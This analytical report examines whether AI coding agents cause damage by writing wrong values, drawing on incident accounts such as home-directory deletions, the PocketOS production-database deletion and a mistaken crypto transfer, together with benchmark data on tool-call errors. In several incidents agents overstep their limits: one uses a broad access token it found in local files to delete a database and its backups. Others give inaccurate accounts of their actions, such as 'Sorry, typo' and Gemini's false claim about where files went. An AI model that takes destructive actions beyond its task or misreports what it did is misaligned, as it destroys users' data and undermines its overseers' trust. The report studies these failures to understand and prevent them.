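This command looks more like a slip than any other in the table, because three of its arguments fit the request and the fourth is unrelated to it. Claude called the fourth argument accidental, but the quoted command doesn't show why `~/` was there. Docker, a company that sells isolated environments for coding agents, says the reason is unknown but suggests that the agent may have included the home directory in the clean-up on purpose, used `~/` as a harmless separator, or imitated a command from its training data. Even the last two wouldn't strictly be copying errors, since there was no correct string for the model to miscopy.

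Docker doesn't mention that the agent may have copied all four names correctly from a directory listing. All four arguments end in a slash, as folder names do in some listings. This would be possible if the repository contained a folder literally named `~`. Nothing in the post suggests that it did, but there was such a folder in a case reported ten days earlier.

Docker summarises a GitHub issue in which Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake. When it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the unquoted `~` with the path of the real home directory. The model had copied the name correctly but needed to write it differently, for example as `./~`. The shell followed its rules, and by the test that Yang and colleagues use, the error was the model's, although the case resembles a changed call. Docker is also wrong to blame the December deletion on a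 trailing slash, since this case shows that `~` without a slash is just as destructive.

The July 2026 deletions involve `$HOME`, which the shell replaces with the value of the variable. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, Codex had full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real one. Sottiaux doesn't give a command, but two lines like these would have that effect:

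```
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the program it starts, so in the second line `$HOME` refers to the user's own directory again. A spelling check would find no error in either line.

Of the ten incidents, this one has the most authoritative source for its cause, because OpenAI, which makes the agent, looked into several cases. But OpenAI has an interest in pointing to settings that users chose, and Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake" doesn't explain why the model confused the two directories. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI planned to publish a post-mortem. The article misdescribes the mechanism by calling `$HOME` a temporary directory variable.

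The evidence in the October 2025 case is much weaker. According to Docker, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` on an Ubuntu system from the root, the folder that contains all others. The log held thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`. These messages show where the deletion went, but not what the model wrote. Docker attributes the deletion to a command that expanded into a more destructive one. An empty variable could cause this. If `BUILD` has no value, `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`. But a mistyped path or a deliberate choice of the root folder would have produced the same messages.

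### "Sorry, typo"

In August 2026, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer, and the agent deleted their user profile. It explained, "Sorry, typo." Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives the command as `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. The path is spelled correctly and names a real folder, since a Unix-style shell on Windows writes `C:\Users\harih\` as `/c/Users/harih/`.

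Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the Windows form of the path, mistook the Unix form for a backup in the wrong place, and deleted it. In that case, the agent wrote the path it intended but was wrong about what the folder contained. It could also have meant a folder inside the profile, such as `/c/Users/harih/backup/`, and left off the last part, which would be a copying error. The user wrote that the agent put the backup in the wrong directory and then ran the deletion, which fits both readings. A record of where the backup went would help decide between them. The user also wrote that the agent had deleted the "entire drive", although the command covers only one profile.

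The agent's own term for the error adds little evidence about its cause, because the model produced it after the deletion. In a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini incident, mirrored by frontpage, programmers disagreed about whether such explanations are useful. One argued that a model asked for its reasons only imitates a person answering the question. Another replied that the model can at least reread the conversation, including parts that the tool may hide from the user. A third suggested making up a conversation and asking the model why it had acted that way, and said it would readily explain things it never did. If so, a fluent explanation is not evidence of what caused the error.

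An agent's statement is more useful when it contains something other people can check. Claude's report that the December log contained `~/` can be checked against the log, but "typo" is a claim about why the model wrote something, which the user has no way to look up.

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe posted a similar statement from an agent on a Google forum. The agent said it had tried to delete a folder named `[id]` and "accidentally" removed the directory of the whole web app. The command it quoted, `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, contains no path. The model may have mistyped the path or chosen the parent folder. Software may also have altered the command, since it starts a second shell, cmd.exe, and square brackets have a special meaning in some shells. The word "accidentally" would fit any of these explanations.

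Two other Windows cases follow the same pattern. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that should have removed Python's temporary folders but erased a drive because of a misplaced backslash. The article calls this a typo, but parsers treat backslashes specially, so it could also have been a quoting error. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* describes a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity who lost the contents of drive `D:` when the agent tried to clear a project cache.

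In all three cases, the deletion hit a folder above the intended one, or the whole drive. A truncated path would explain this, and the model, the harness or a shell could have truncated it. These cases are among the better candidates for the second explanation, but only a record of the command at each hand-over could confirm it.

### Correct names and missing facts

A Windows junction looks like a folder but points to another folder elsewhere. In September 2026, Claude Code was repairing software that analyses stock-options data and had to rebuild a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted files there. The deletion also damaged the Git repository so badly that the files' history was lost. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs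 run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

The two articles are not independent, because SC Media UK cites TechRadar, which relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The mechanism is still plausible, because agents did similar damage in nearly every ROGUE-AI replication session that involved links. If the account is right, the agent may have spelled every path correctly and still done the damage.

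In the Gemini incident of July 2025, the agent tried to move files into a folder that didn't exist. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked Google's Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent moved the files anyway. On Windows, a command such as `move notes.txt new` puts the file into the folder `new` if that folder exists, and otherwise renames the file to `new`. As Slashdot explains, each file therefore overwrote the previous one, and only the last survived.

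Accounts differ on how the agent missed the failure. Gemini told Gupta that the command had "likely failed silently", which would mean the software was partly to blame for not returning an error. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, the model was to blame because it failed to recognise that the command hadn't worked. The output the agent received would settle the question. Gemini also told Gupta that the files had gone to an unknown location, when all but one no longer existed. The database lists only one report on the incident, so its entry doesn't add independent confirmation.

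In the PocketOS case of April 2026, the agent apparently copied a long random identifier correctly. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it through a single request to Railway, the hosting provider. The request was `volumeDelete`, followed by the identifier of a storage volume. If the agent had miscopied the identifier, it would almost certainly have matched no volume, and the request would have failed.

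The other details also suggest a choice. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the agent's original task was in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, searched local files and found an access token with broad permissions. The agent later said it had guessed instead of checking. In the explanation quoted in Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026), it wrote that it had decided to delete the volume to fix the credential problem. The agent's stated reasons are no more reliable here than in the "typo" case, but Railway could check the token and the request.

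Accounts of the damage differ, though each may have been true at the time it describes. Crane wrote that all reservations from the previous three months were gone, while Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days after a 30-hour outage. Particle.news adds that Railway confirmed the recovery and introduced a delay before deletions take effect.

### Three causes for one wallet transfer

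Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and a Twitter account. In February 2026, a stranger asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320. The agent sent 52,439,283 tokens of another currency, LOBSTAR, instead of a few hundred dollars' worth. People have offered at least three explanations for this number.

ChainCatcher describes a decimal error: the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a database entry with a text generated by AI, says that the agent misunderstood a request for a small donation. The agent's builder, pashpashpash, blames lost memory and describes how it happened:

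1. Strangers created the LOBSTAR token and gave the agent 5% of the total supply.
2. The agent produced a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters. The model's provider rejected it, and the session could no longer continue.
3. The builder started a new session. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts before compaction, but the crash had bypassed this step.
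4. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit of buying tokens for people who begged for money. It no longer knew about its 5%.
5. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and saw 52 million. It took this for the purchase and sent everything.

Two checks favour the builder's account over the decimal theory. The transfer emptied the wallet of LOBSTAR, according to both the builder and the OECD entry, and a thousandfold error would match the whole balance only by coincidence. The price also fits poorly with an intended transfer of 52,439 tokens worth $320. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at $441,788, or about 0.84 cents per token, and at that price $320 would buy about 38,000 tokens. The 52,439 figure may simply be the transferred amount with the decimal point moved. This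 second check is weaker because the token's price changed quickly.

If the builder is right, the agent read its balance correctly and sent that amount, which was wrong because the agent didn't know where most of the tokens had come from. The overlong tool name was an error in a string, but it stopped the session instead of changing the amount, and the builder doesn't know what caused the error. The builder had access to the agent's records but still had to infer the agent's assumptions from its actions.

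The size of the loss is also uncertain. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000. The builder writes that attention from the mistake generated trading fees and that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

Anyone who counted causes from such sources would record a numerical error, a misread request or a memory failure, depending on which account they used.

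### No category for a wrong character

Al Hasan and Biswas labelled their 547 confirmed safety failures by what happened as well as by contributing factors. Three annotators chose from 33 risk types and could assign more than one to a failure. The table shows the three most frequent types and two that are similar to wrong values.

| Risk type | Failures | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
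| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% |
| Misuse of a function, such as arguments in the wrong order | 9 | 1.6% |
| Invented file-system state | 1 | 0.2% |

No type in the list covers a wrong character, a misspelled identifier or a miscount. The list would probably include misspelled targets if users had often complained about them, because the annotators could add types when the reports described something new, and they kept one type for a single case, an invented home directory.

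But like the wrong-target label in ROGUE-AI, the types describe what went wrong, not what led the model to write a particular string. All the home-directory deletions would count as destructive operations, whatever their cause, and some of the 134 may have resulted from a wrong character.

Without session records, the annotators couldn't have recognised a copying error in every report, so finding none among 547 doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 0.5%, as it normally would. In a sample of 15 failures, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. With so few cases, the software's true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Their examples of software failures also go beyond changed calls to include agents that acted outside their project.

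The selection of reports makes the data even less suitable for testing the second explanation. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because their users mostly reported problems with the tools and their local environments. They also removed set-up errors and bugs that did no operational damage. These exclusions would remove many changed calls, since they usually result in a failed program or a wasted retry.

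### Why the reports give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many commands the agents ran. OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6 refers to a handful of reports and, according to The Decoder, describes the deletions as extremely rare, but neither description comes with a number of commands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were five reports and that the model had run 10 million commands with access to users' files. If users reported every deletion, the rate would be 1 in 2 million commands. If they reported only one in a hundred, it would be 1 in 20,000.

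Counts over time have the same weakness. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 47 labels for failures in June 2025 and 100 in July. The agents may have become more dangerous, but the increase could also come from more users or a greater willingness to report problems. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a security company that sells a product for monitoring agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. This confirms that such cases are numerous, but the list doesn't include the number of calls that went well.

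People also report some errors far more readily than others. Of the 547 failures, 326 had high or critical severity. If an agent misspells a path and gets an error message, it can correct the path within seconds, and the user has nothing to report. Copying errors of this kind could be common and still be almost absent from the incident data. Public reports may also overrepresent permissive set-ups. Fortune reports that some programmers save time by letting agents make more decisions without asking, and the GPT-5.6 deletions occurred most often when the protections were off.

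Finally, incident reports often lack a record of the command. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user gives the time of the deletion, the model and the access mode, but not the command. The user noticed the deletion only when the project appeared empty and files were also gone from the desktop and other folders. This description could fit a mistyped path, a command that lost its quotation marks, or a deliberate clean-up of the wrong folder.

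The most destructive errors may also erase the evidence of their cause. Claude Code keeps its settings and credentials in the home directory, so a command that deletes this directory can remove the agent's files along with the user's. LovesWorkin still had a log for Claude to read, but other users may have lost theirs.

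## How often agents pass wrong values in tests, and whether newer models do so less

A benchmark can be used to calculate an error rate, unlike incident reports, because its designers choose the tasks and know the right answer to each. Tool-use benchmarks test whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments. Their usefulness for measuring errors in exact values depends on how they score each call.

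### How a benchmark scores a wrong digit

Suppose an agent has to refund $40 to `acct_7H9j3` but writes `acct_7H9j2`.

Some benchmarks match the arguments of the call against accepted answers. The best-known version of this method comes from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). A program splits the call into its function name, parameters and values and compares each part with the accepted answers, without running the call. A value that ends in 2 instead of 3 doesn't match, so the call fails. However, the checker ignores common punctuation in text values, so it would accept `run1047` in place of `run-1047`, even though a shell would treat them as different names.

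Strict matching can also mark a harmless call as wrong. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) tested a small model that operates phone functions. The model often left out an optional setting, such as `dial_call: false`. The checker counted each omission as an error, although the call would still have worked correctly.

Other benchmarks, such as the τ-bench family of customer service tests from the company Sierra, run the calls on a test database and compare the final records with the correct ones. If `acct_7H9j2` belongs to another customer, the refund appears in the wrong record and the agent fails the task. If the account doesn't exist, the tool returns an error, and an agent that then corrects the number can still pass. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reduces the whole database to a short fingerprint and gives a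 score of zero for any wrong, missing or extra change.

A benchmark can also use a language model to judge the agent's calls. In *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the user's request, the agent's calls and the correct calls, which humans have verified. It first matches the tool names and then decides whether the arguments mean the same thing. It accepts differences in formatting but should reject a different account number.

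| Scoring method | `acct_7H9j2` doesn't exist | `acct_7H9j2` belongs to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Matching arguments | fail | fail |
| Final database | pass, if the agent corrects the call | fail |
| Judge | fail, if the judge notices the digit | fail, if the judge notices the digit |

Only the database comparison separates harmful typos from harmless ones, but it doesn't show why a task failed. Tasks in a recent addition to the τ-bench family require 9.5 tool calls on average, and Sierra notes that skipping a step or doing steps in the wrong order also leaves the database in the wrong state.

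The newest versions of these benchmarks test even more skills. The Gorilla project, which runs the Berkeley leaderboard, announced version 4 in July 2025, adding tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to formats. Sierra's τ³-bench, from March 2026, adds document search and voice calls. A model's overall score on either is a poor measure of how often it gets digits wrong, so the useful evidence comes from studies that sorted errors by type.

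### Wrong values among other errors

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and sorted the results with its checker. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type of value | Missing argument | Unreadable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
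| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4 | 85.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.0% | 9.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The 18 models passed a wrong value in 3.2% to 9.5% of their calls. In a second test with 35,781 calls from another data set, five of the smaller models did so in 2.8% to 6.2% of calls.

These rates are dozens of times higher than the one error in 1,000 calls assumed in the first section's example, and strong models have far lower error rates when they copy isolated strings. But the category covers every plausible value that doesn't match the accepted answers, so it includes misunderstanding which city the user meant as well as dropping a digit.

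Model size also made little difference, which would be odd if most of these errors were slips. The nine models with about 8 billion parameters wrote a wrong value in 6.1% of calls on average, and the four with 70 billion did so in 5.2%. Unclear requests or incomplete lists of accepted answers could explain errors that persist in much larger models. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* attributes some of its model's mismatches to ambiguous labels, but Yeats and colleagues don't divide the wrong values any further.

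The 18 models are also old and fairly small. Xu and colleagues tested stronger models, mostly from 2026, on 2,500 Chinese requests that required a tool. They assigned each failed request to one category.

| Model | Required tool missing | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Other wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
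| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.4 appears to write the fewest wrong values because it made fewer complete attempts. It failed to call a required tool in a third of the requests, and those requests can't appear in the last column. Among the requests where each model called every required tool, the rate of wrong values is 4.9% for Gemini, 5.6% for GPT-5.4 and 6.3% for Claude.

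Wrong values other than dates accounted for only 7% to 17% of each model's failures on these requests. In every model, a missing tool and a wrong date or time were each more common reasons for failure. Some of the date errors may be counting errors, such as being a day off when working out "next Friday", and others may be disagreements about which Friday the user meant, but the study doesn't separate the two.

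The rates also depend heavily on which requests are tested. With a larger share of easy requests, the rate of wrong values fell to between 1.5% and 3.0%. Small differences between the models may come from errors by the judge. When three people reviewed a sample of the judge's decisions, they agreed with all of those about missing tools but with only 88% to 93% of those about arguments.

*Agent Seer* (2026) shows that many wrong values can have little to do with copying. It evaluates a pipeline that writes sample tool calls for testing agents. Of the 360 records with faulty arguments, the main problem was inaccurate values in 223, the wrong format in 35 and the wrong type in 31. The pipeline did worst on ambiguous optional arguments, for which there was no correct string to copy.

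### Names and numbers over the phone

Voice agents often have to take down a name, an email address or an order number before they can do anything else. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer service tasks. The systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing.

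To find out why, two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and identified the first serious error in each. The calls came from two groups of tasks. Text models could solve the tasks in the first group, but most of the voice systems failed them even with clear audio. Most of the voice systems completed the tasks in the second group with clear audio but failed them under realistic conditions.

| First serious error | Tasks failed with clear audio | Tasks failed only in realistic conditions |
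|---|---|---|
| The agent misheard something | 10 | 16 |
| The agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| The agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| The agent stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| The simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Mishearing caused 26 of the 91 failures, and reasoning errors caused 29. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. Sierra describes authentication as the bottleneck, because an agent that mishears the name can't open the account. In these cases the wrong value stopped the task rather than causing an unsafe action, such as a refund to the wrong person.

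Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven systems that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. Systems that transcribed names, dates and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Those that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Part of this could be because the systems that transcribed better also had better language models, which is hard to rule out with only seven systems.

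The usual measure of transcription quality is the share of wrong words, so a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code scores almost perfectly even though the code is useless. The database comparison also misses some errors, because an agent can make the correct booking and then read the wrong code aloud to the caller. EVA-Bench therefore checks the agent's speech separately, and the most common faults in those checks were wrong, missing or similar-sounding characters in names and codes.

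These results are weak evidence about agents that receive a path as text, because the main difficulty here, as with the Swedish receipts, is perceiving the value rather than reproducing it.

### Why success on one try hides rare errors

Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks a model gets right in one try. A long agent session is more demanding because one wrong value may be enough to cause harm. If each call is independently right with probability *p*, all *n* calls in a session are right with probability *p*^*n*.

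For *p* = 0.999 and 500 calls:

**0.999^500 ≈ 0.61**

An agent that gets 99.9% of its calls right would therefore write at least one wrong value in about 39% of its runs. For 90% of such runs to be free of errors, it could make only about one error in 4,700 calls.

A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't measure rates this low. A model that gets one value in 1,000 wrong has a 47% chance of getting all 750 values right in a test the size of the one Yeats and colleagues ran. A model with a tenth of that error rate has a 93% chance. If both get full marks, the test doesn't show which is safer.

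EVA-Bench gave each system five tries at each scenario. The most accurate system, which used GPT-5.4, passed 50% of single tries. It passed at least one of five tries in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 22%. A try could also fail because of other errors, such as misstating a company policy, so these figures don't measure wrong values alone.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to simple questions, which typically take people about a minute each. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four. Each group tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries at each. The same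 five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The exam can also be used to test the assumption that errors are independent. If errors were independent, the five models' single-try scores would imply about a 60% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The measured figure is much higher, at 86%, because a model gets some questions wrong every time and most others right every time. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries.

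An agent's wrong values may cluster in the same way. A model that always misspells one Korean folder name but makes no other mistakes could have the same average error rate as one that makes mistakes at random. Fewer of its runs would go wrong than *p*^*n* predicts, but every run that involved that folder would fail, even if repeated.

The exam's error rates can't be applied to tool calls, because the models had no tools and answered each question in a single turn. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 23% in which a model miscounted objects in an image. Of the 303 miscounts, 173 were near misses, typically off by one.

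A smaller group of errors is closer to copying errors. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, and in 42 of these it worked out the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer. The smallest models produced 111 of the 132 cases, which suggests that this kind of error has become rare in the strongest models.

### The dispute over progress

The exam results include successive versions of two leading models. The table gives the estimated share of question groups in which each model would get all 16 answers right.

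| Model | All questions | Arithmetic, symbols and instructions | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Both newer models are clearly more consistent overall. Some of the older Claude model's failures were refusals, but the gain remains large even if refusals and cut-off answers count as correct. But most of the progress was in vision. The middle column is the most relevant to exact values because it covers tasks such as editing strings, sorting lists and following strict formatting rules. The gains there are smaller, and with only 40 groups of questions, the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both pairs of models.

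Direct comparisons of wrong values in tool calls across model versions are scarcer and involve much weaker models. In the data from Yeats and colleagues, IBM's Granite 3.1 wrote 46 wrong values in 750 calls and Granite 3.2 wrote 45. The open model Hermes 2 Pro wrote 43 and its successor Hermes 3 wrote 44. On the larger set of 35,781 calls, Hermes 3 had a lower rate of wrong values (2.8%) than Hermes 2 Pro (3.5%). A real improvement of that size is easy to miss in a test with 750 calls.

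The best-known evidence against steady progress is Ronacher's July 2026 report that newer Claude models used the edit tool of the coding harness Pi worse than older ones. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique` and `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the calls. None of the older Claude models did this. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts to continue failed this way.

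Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, has a simpler edit tool, accepts several alternative names for its arguments and silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trained the newer models in a similar environment, a call with an invented field could still complete the task and earn a reward, so training would have done little to discourage invented fields. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its training to confirm this. The OpenAI models that Ronacher tested didn't have the problem.

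The rejected calls that Ronacher inspected contained no copying errors, so this is a decline in the form of the call, not in the accuracy of its values. The calls weren't dangerous in Pi, because it didn't run them. They could be riskier in a harness that discards unexpected fields and runs the rest of the call. For example, a model might add `requireUnique: true` to make sure that an edit applies only if the text occurs once, and the edit would go ahead without that condition. Ronacher doesn't report any damage of this kind.

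A benchmark made up of single calls would have missed this regression, because a fresh request to edit a file didn't trigger it. The problem appeared only in some long sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a fault. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Ronacher's results don't show whether they have the same problem.

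The two sides of the dispute rely on different measurements. Newer models answer simple questions more consistently, but at least two of them followed an unfamiliar tool's format less reliably than their predecessors. Neither result shows whether the strongest models now write fewer wrong account numbers. Fewer wrong values might not reduce harm much, because differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm in Wang and colleagues' replications.

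### No count of unsafe breaches

None of these benchmarks measures how often a copying or counting error causes an agent to break a safety constraint. A test that did would have to show that the agent could see or work out the right value but wrote a different one, that the wrong value referred to something the agent wasn't allowed to touch, and that the action took effect. Argument matching shows only that the value was wrong. The database comparison shows that the wrong record changed, but not whether the cause was a slip, a misunderstanding or a skipped step.

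A benchmark could combine the two methods by recording every call, picking out values that differ by a character or two from an identifier in the conversation, and checking whether any of those calls changed the wrong record. The test data would need to include records with nearly identical identifiers, such as `acct_7H9j2` and `acct_7H9j3`, because otherwise most calls with a wrong account number would fail.

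Such a test would have to be large, but it is feasible. About 30,000 calls without a breach would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, if the errors are independent. Yeats and colleagues ran more calls than that on each of five models, but their calls were single requests. A test of agents would also need long sessions with repetitive text and many similar names, where copying is harder.

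## When a wrong character fails safely and when it reaches a real target

A refund sent to a miscopied account number fails if nobody holds that number, so the error does harm only if the number belongs to someone. The expected-harm calculation therefore includes the share of errors that match a real target. That share depends mainly on density, the proportion of possible strings that are in use.

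### UUIDs, account numbers and amounts

Assume for now that errors are random, so that a model replaces one character and every replacement is equally likely.

A standard random UUID contains 122 random bits, which allows about 5.3 × 10^36 different values. If a company has a million other records, the chance that a UUID with one wrong character belongs to one of them is about

**1,000,000 ÷ (5.3 × 10^36) ≈ 2 × 10^−31**

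An agent could make a billion such errors per second for the age of the universe and would almost certainly never reach another record.

Eight-digit account numbers are far more crowded. There are 100 million of them, and if a bank has assigned 50 million at random, a one-digit error gives a real account half the time. If the bank instead assigned them in order, from 00000000 to 49999999, an error in any of the last seven digits always gives a real account, and an error in the first digit does so in four cases out of nine. Averaged over all eight digits, 93% of one-digit errors give a real account.

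An amount with a wrong digit is almost always still a valid amount. Suppose an agent should pay $1,250.00 from an account that holds $5,000. The amount has six digits, so there are 54 possible one-digit errors. Only five of these produce an amount above the balance, and the bank would pay the other 49. Of those 49, 18 change only the cents, while the worst, $4,250.00, overpays by $3,000.

| Exact value | One-character errors that give a usable value |
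|---|---|
| UUID, a million other records | about 2 in 10^31 |
| Eight-digit account number, half in use at random | 50% |
| Eight-digit account number, half in use in order | 93% |
| $1,250.00 with a balance of $5,000 | 91% |

Some developers choose identifiers that make a wrong character less likely to reach a real target. *ADR013* (2025), a design decision for the British government's publishing software, replaces simple numbers with UUIDs. The developers worried that someone could change a number in a fact-checking email, by accident or on purpose, and check the wrong edition of a document.

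Several engineers recommend replacing UUIDs with short numbers for language models. In Hale's test with 100 identifiers, the switch cut Claude Haiku's average number of errors from 48.5 to 5.5 per run. But short numbers leave fewer unused values, so a larger share of the remaining errors reach a real item. If the labels run from 0 to 99, for example, any wrong digit in label 47 gives another real item.

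An identifier that matches nothing can still cause problems. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, includes a case in which an agent invented a colleague's user ID and the database kept the old assignment. In another, a personnel case went to the wrong person. But some agents searched for an incident under the wrong kind of identifier, found nothing, and created a new incident instead of updating the existing one. A low density of valid identifiers protects only actions that need an existing target, such as a deletion or a refund. An agent that saves a backup under a misspelled name will often create a new file.

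### A shortened path names a larger folder

Paths need separate treatment because they are nested. An account number that loses its last digits usually has the wrong length, so the bank rejects it, but a path that loses its last part points to the parent folder, which exists whenever the original folder does.

The path `/data/atlas/run-1047` has 20 characters, so there are 19 ways to cut it short. Most leave a path like `/data/atlas/run-1`, which probably doesn't exist. The other five leave `/`, or else `/data` or `/data/atlas` with or without a final slash. Each of these three folders contains the intended folder and everything beside it. Current versions of `rm` refuse to delete `/` itself by default, but they will delete the other two.

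Two other small errors have the same effect. One is the empty variable described earlier: if `RUN` has no value, `rm -rf "/data/atlas/$RUN"` deletes the whole of `atlas`. A single stray space is as bad:

`rm -rf /data/atlas /run-1047`

The shell now reads two paths. `rm` deletes the whole of `atlas` and skips `/run-1047`, which doesn't exist, without an error.

Replacing a character in a path is less dangerous unless the folders have consecutive numbers. If `atlas` contained every run from 1000 to 1499, 22 of the 36 possible one-digit errors in `run-1047` would name another run. The agent would then delete one wrong folder, whereas a truncated path could make it delete all 500. An estimate of expected harm based only on how many errors reach a real target would count both mistakes equally.

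### Errors drawn towards strings already in view

The tiny probability for UUIDs holds only if errors are random. As the section on copying explained, a model that copies by context can lose its place and continue from a similar string elsewhere in the text. That other string is often a real identifier. If a share *s* of all errors are complete swaps with another real identifier and the rest are random, then

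**share that name something real = s + (1 − s) × density**

If one error in 20 is a swap, the share of errors that reach a real target rises from practically zero to 5% for UUIDs, but only from 50% to 52.5% for account numbers with half the values in use. Swaps therefore matter most for identifiers where other errors rarely reach a real target.

The best evidence that wrong answers come from the surrounding text is from a study of words, not identifiers. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave language models a stream of entries such as "visual art: impressionism". Each of 46 categories received up to 300 values, one after another, and the models then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. A program sorted 15,162 wrong answers from 54 models.

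| Wrong answer | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared | 0.9% | 0.2% |

When a model gave a wrong value, it had taken that value from elsewhere in the text about 95% of the time when asked for the first value and 98% when asked for the latest. Wang and Sun had earlier found in *Unable to Forget* (2025) that errors on the same kind of task came from overwritten values. Accuracy fell as the number of competing values grew, even when the text stayed the same length, and telling the models to ignore the old values helped little.

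These percentages shouldn't be used as an estimate of *s*. The values were real words and phrases, which are much harder to misspell than a random string. Also, the hard part was working out which value was the latest, so in most of the errors the model chose the wrong value but spelled it correctly.

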